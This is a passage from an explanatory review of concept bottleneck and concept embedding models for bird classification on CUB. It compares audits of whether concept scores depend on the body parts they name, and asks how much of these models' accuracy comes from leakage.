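Their own remedy suggests that better grounding need not reduce accuracy. They compared parts of each photograph with learned prototypes and added losses that keep the network's internal grid aligned with the picture. This raised the location score to between 42.4% and 70.5%, and species accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the black box on every backbone. A cell in a deep network's grid can still contain information from elsewhere in the picture, but concept accuracy fell sharply when they erased the relevant part,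 so the scores did depend on it. Ramachandram also came close to a fully supervised baseline on CUB with a model that assigns each attribute to one body part. With parts marked in under 1% of the training photographs, the model reached about three-quarters of the pointing accuracy it had with all of them marked. Species accuracy hardly changed as more photographs were marked, so it is almost no help in judging whether a model looks in the right place.

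In the audit's last test, which works on any model, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than when they blurred a random place. In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random blur. Yet the same blurring changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Comparing its concept scores before and after the blur would show almost no reason for the new prediction.

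The 33-pixel model again relied on heads. When the blur covered the part that a concept named, the concept's score fell by 0.755 for head parts and by 0.135 for other parts. This also matters when people correct concept scores. If a model's "black wing" score reflects the head, a birdwatcher who checks the wing and changes the score is changing what the final layer has learned to treat as evidence about the head. The audit did not test corrections, so the size of this effect is unknown.

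### An earlier study with a different reading

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had run a similar test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). They blacked out parts of CUB birds and measured how much the concept scores changed. An ordinary CBM's scores changed by 0.113 on average when the mask covered the relevant part and by 0.107 when it covered an unrelated one. For a CEM, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs where possible, partly because a CEM's scores were harder to disturb in tests on drawn shapes. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the small changes on CUB as a sign that the scores do not depend on the part the concept describes.

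The second reading fits the data better. By the earlier study's definition, a good model's scores should change a lot when the relevant part is hidden and little otherwise. A CEM whose scores hardly change under either mask meets only the second condition. On COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, hiding the relevant object changed the ordinary CBM's scores by 0.144, and hiding an unrelated one changed them by 0.095. The CEM's scores changed by 0.024 and 0.020.

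The two studies also differ on which property of the network is responsible. On the drawn shapes, Raman and colleagues found that changes elsewhere in a picture could shift a concept score more in deeper networks, even when they held constant the area of the picture each feature could draw on. The audit found that this area mattered most. But Raman and colleagues measured how far deliberate tampering can move a score, while the audit measured how much the scores reveal about the species. Switching from a ResNet to a BagNet may also change more than the size of that area.

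Raman and colleagues also show why a model can afford to ignore the part it is supposed to check. Suppose s other attributes each settle whether a bird has a black tail with probability at least 1 − α, and each of these clues is present in at least a share β of the photographs. If the clues occur independently, a model that never looks at the tail can get its colour wrong at most this often:

α + (1 − β)ˢ

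With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the limit is about 8%. Per-species labels provide many such clues because the 112 attributes occur in only 200 combinations. Training on more varied combinations made the scores more consistent between pictures that share a concept.

### What an accuracy gap on CUB measures

With per-species labels, the audit's CEM predicts species 4.3 points more accurately than its CBM, but the lead shrinks to less than a point when a probe predicts the species from each model's concept scores. With per-image labels, the CEM is 9.3 points ahead on its own predictions and 5 points behind when the probe uses the concept scores. Almost all of the CEM's advantage on these birds therefore comes from its embeddings, so someone who wants the displayed concepts to account for the answer has little reason to prefer it.

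The choice of labels affects accuracy more than the choice between these designs. Moving from per-species to per-image labels lowers the CBM's accuracy by 14.4 points and the CEM's by 9.4. Koh and colleagues used per-species labels when they found that their joint CBM and a black box differed by only 2.4 points. A CBM can stay that close by recognising the species and reporting its usual attributes, so the small gap doesn't show that visible attributes are enough to identify a bird, and a lead of a point or two for one concept model over another is even weaker evidence of that.

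Like Espinosa Zarlenga, Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless when the list of concepts is incomplete, and they do not want to remove all the extra accuracy. But they want researchers to find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts with it. They suggest publishing the model's accuracy alongside a probe's accuracy on the concept scores, the accuracy achievable from the true annotations and, where possible, the results of localisation or blurring tests.

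The audit's evidence comes from one dataset, CUB, which is unusually prone to the lookup problem. In the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used, two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels, so a model cannot fill in the concepts from the grade alone. The audit also tested only some combinations of its settings. Its CBM and CEM used a smaller backbone and uncropped photographs, so the patch experiments explain their accuracy only indirectly.

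The audit did not include a SENN, but the same probe could be applied to one. If the SENN were much more accurate than a probe on its concept values, that would suggest that much of its accuracy comes from the relevance scores, although some of the gap could arise simply because a probe's weights are fixed. The test is feasible because Sawada and Nakamura's modified SENN already runs on CUB.
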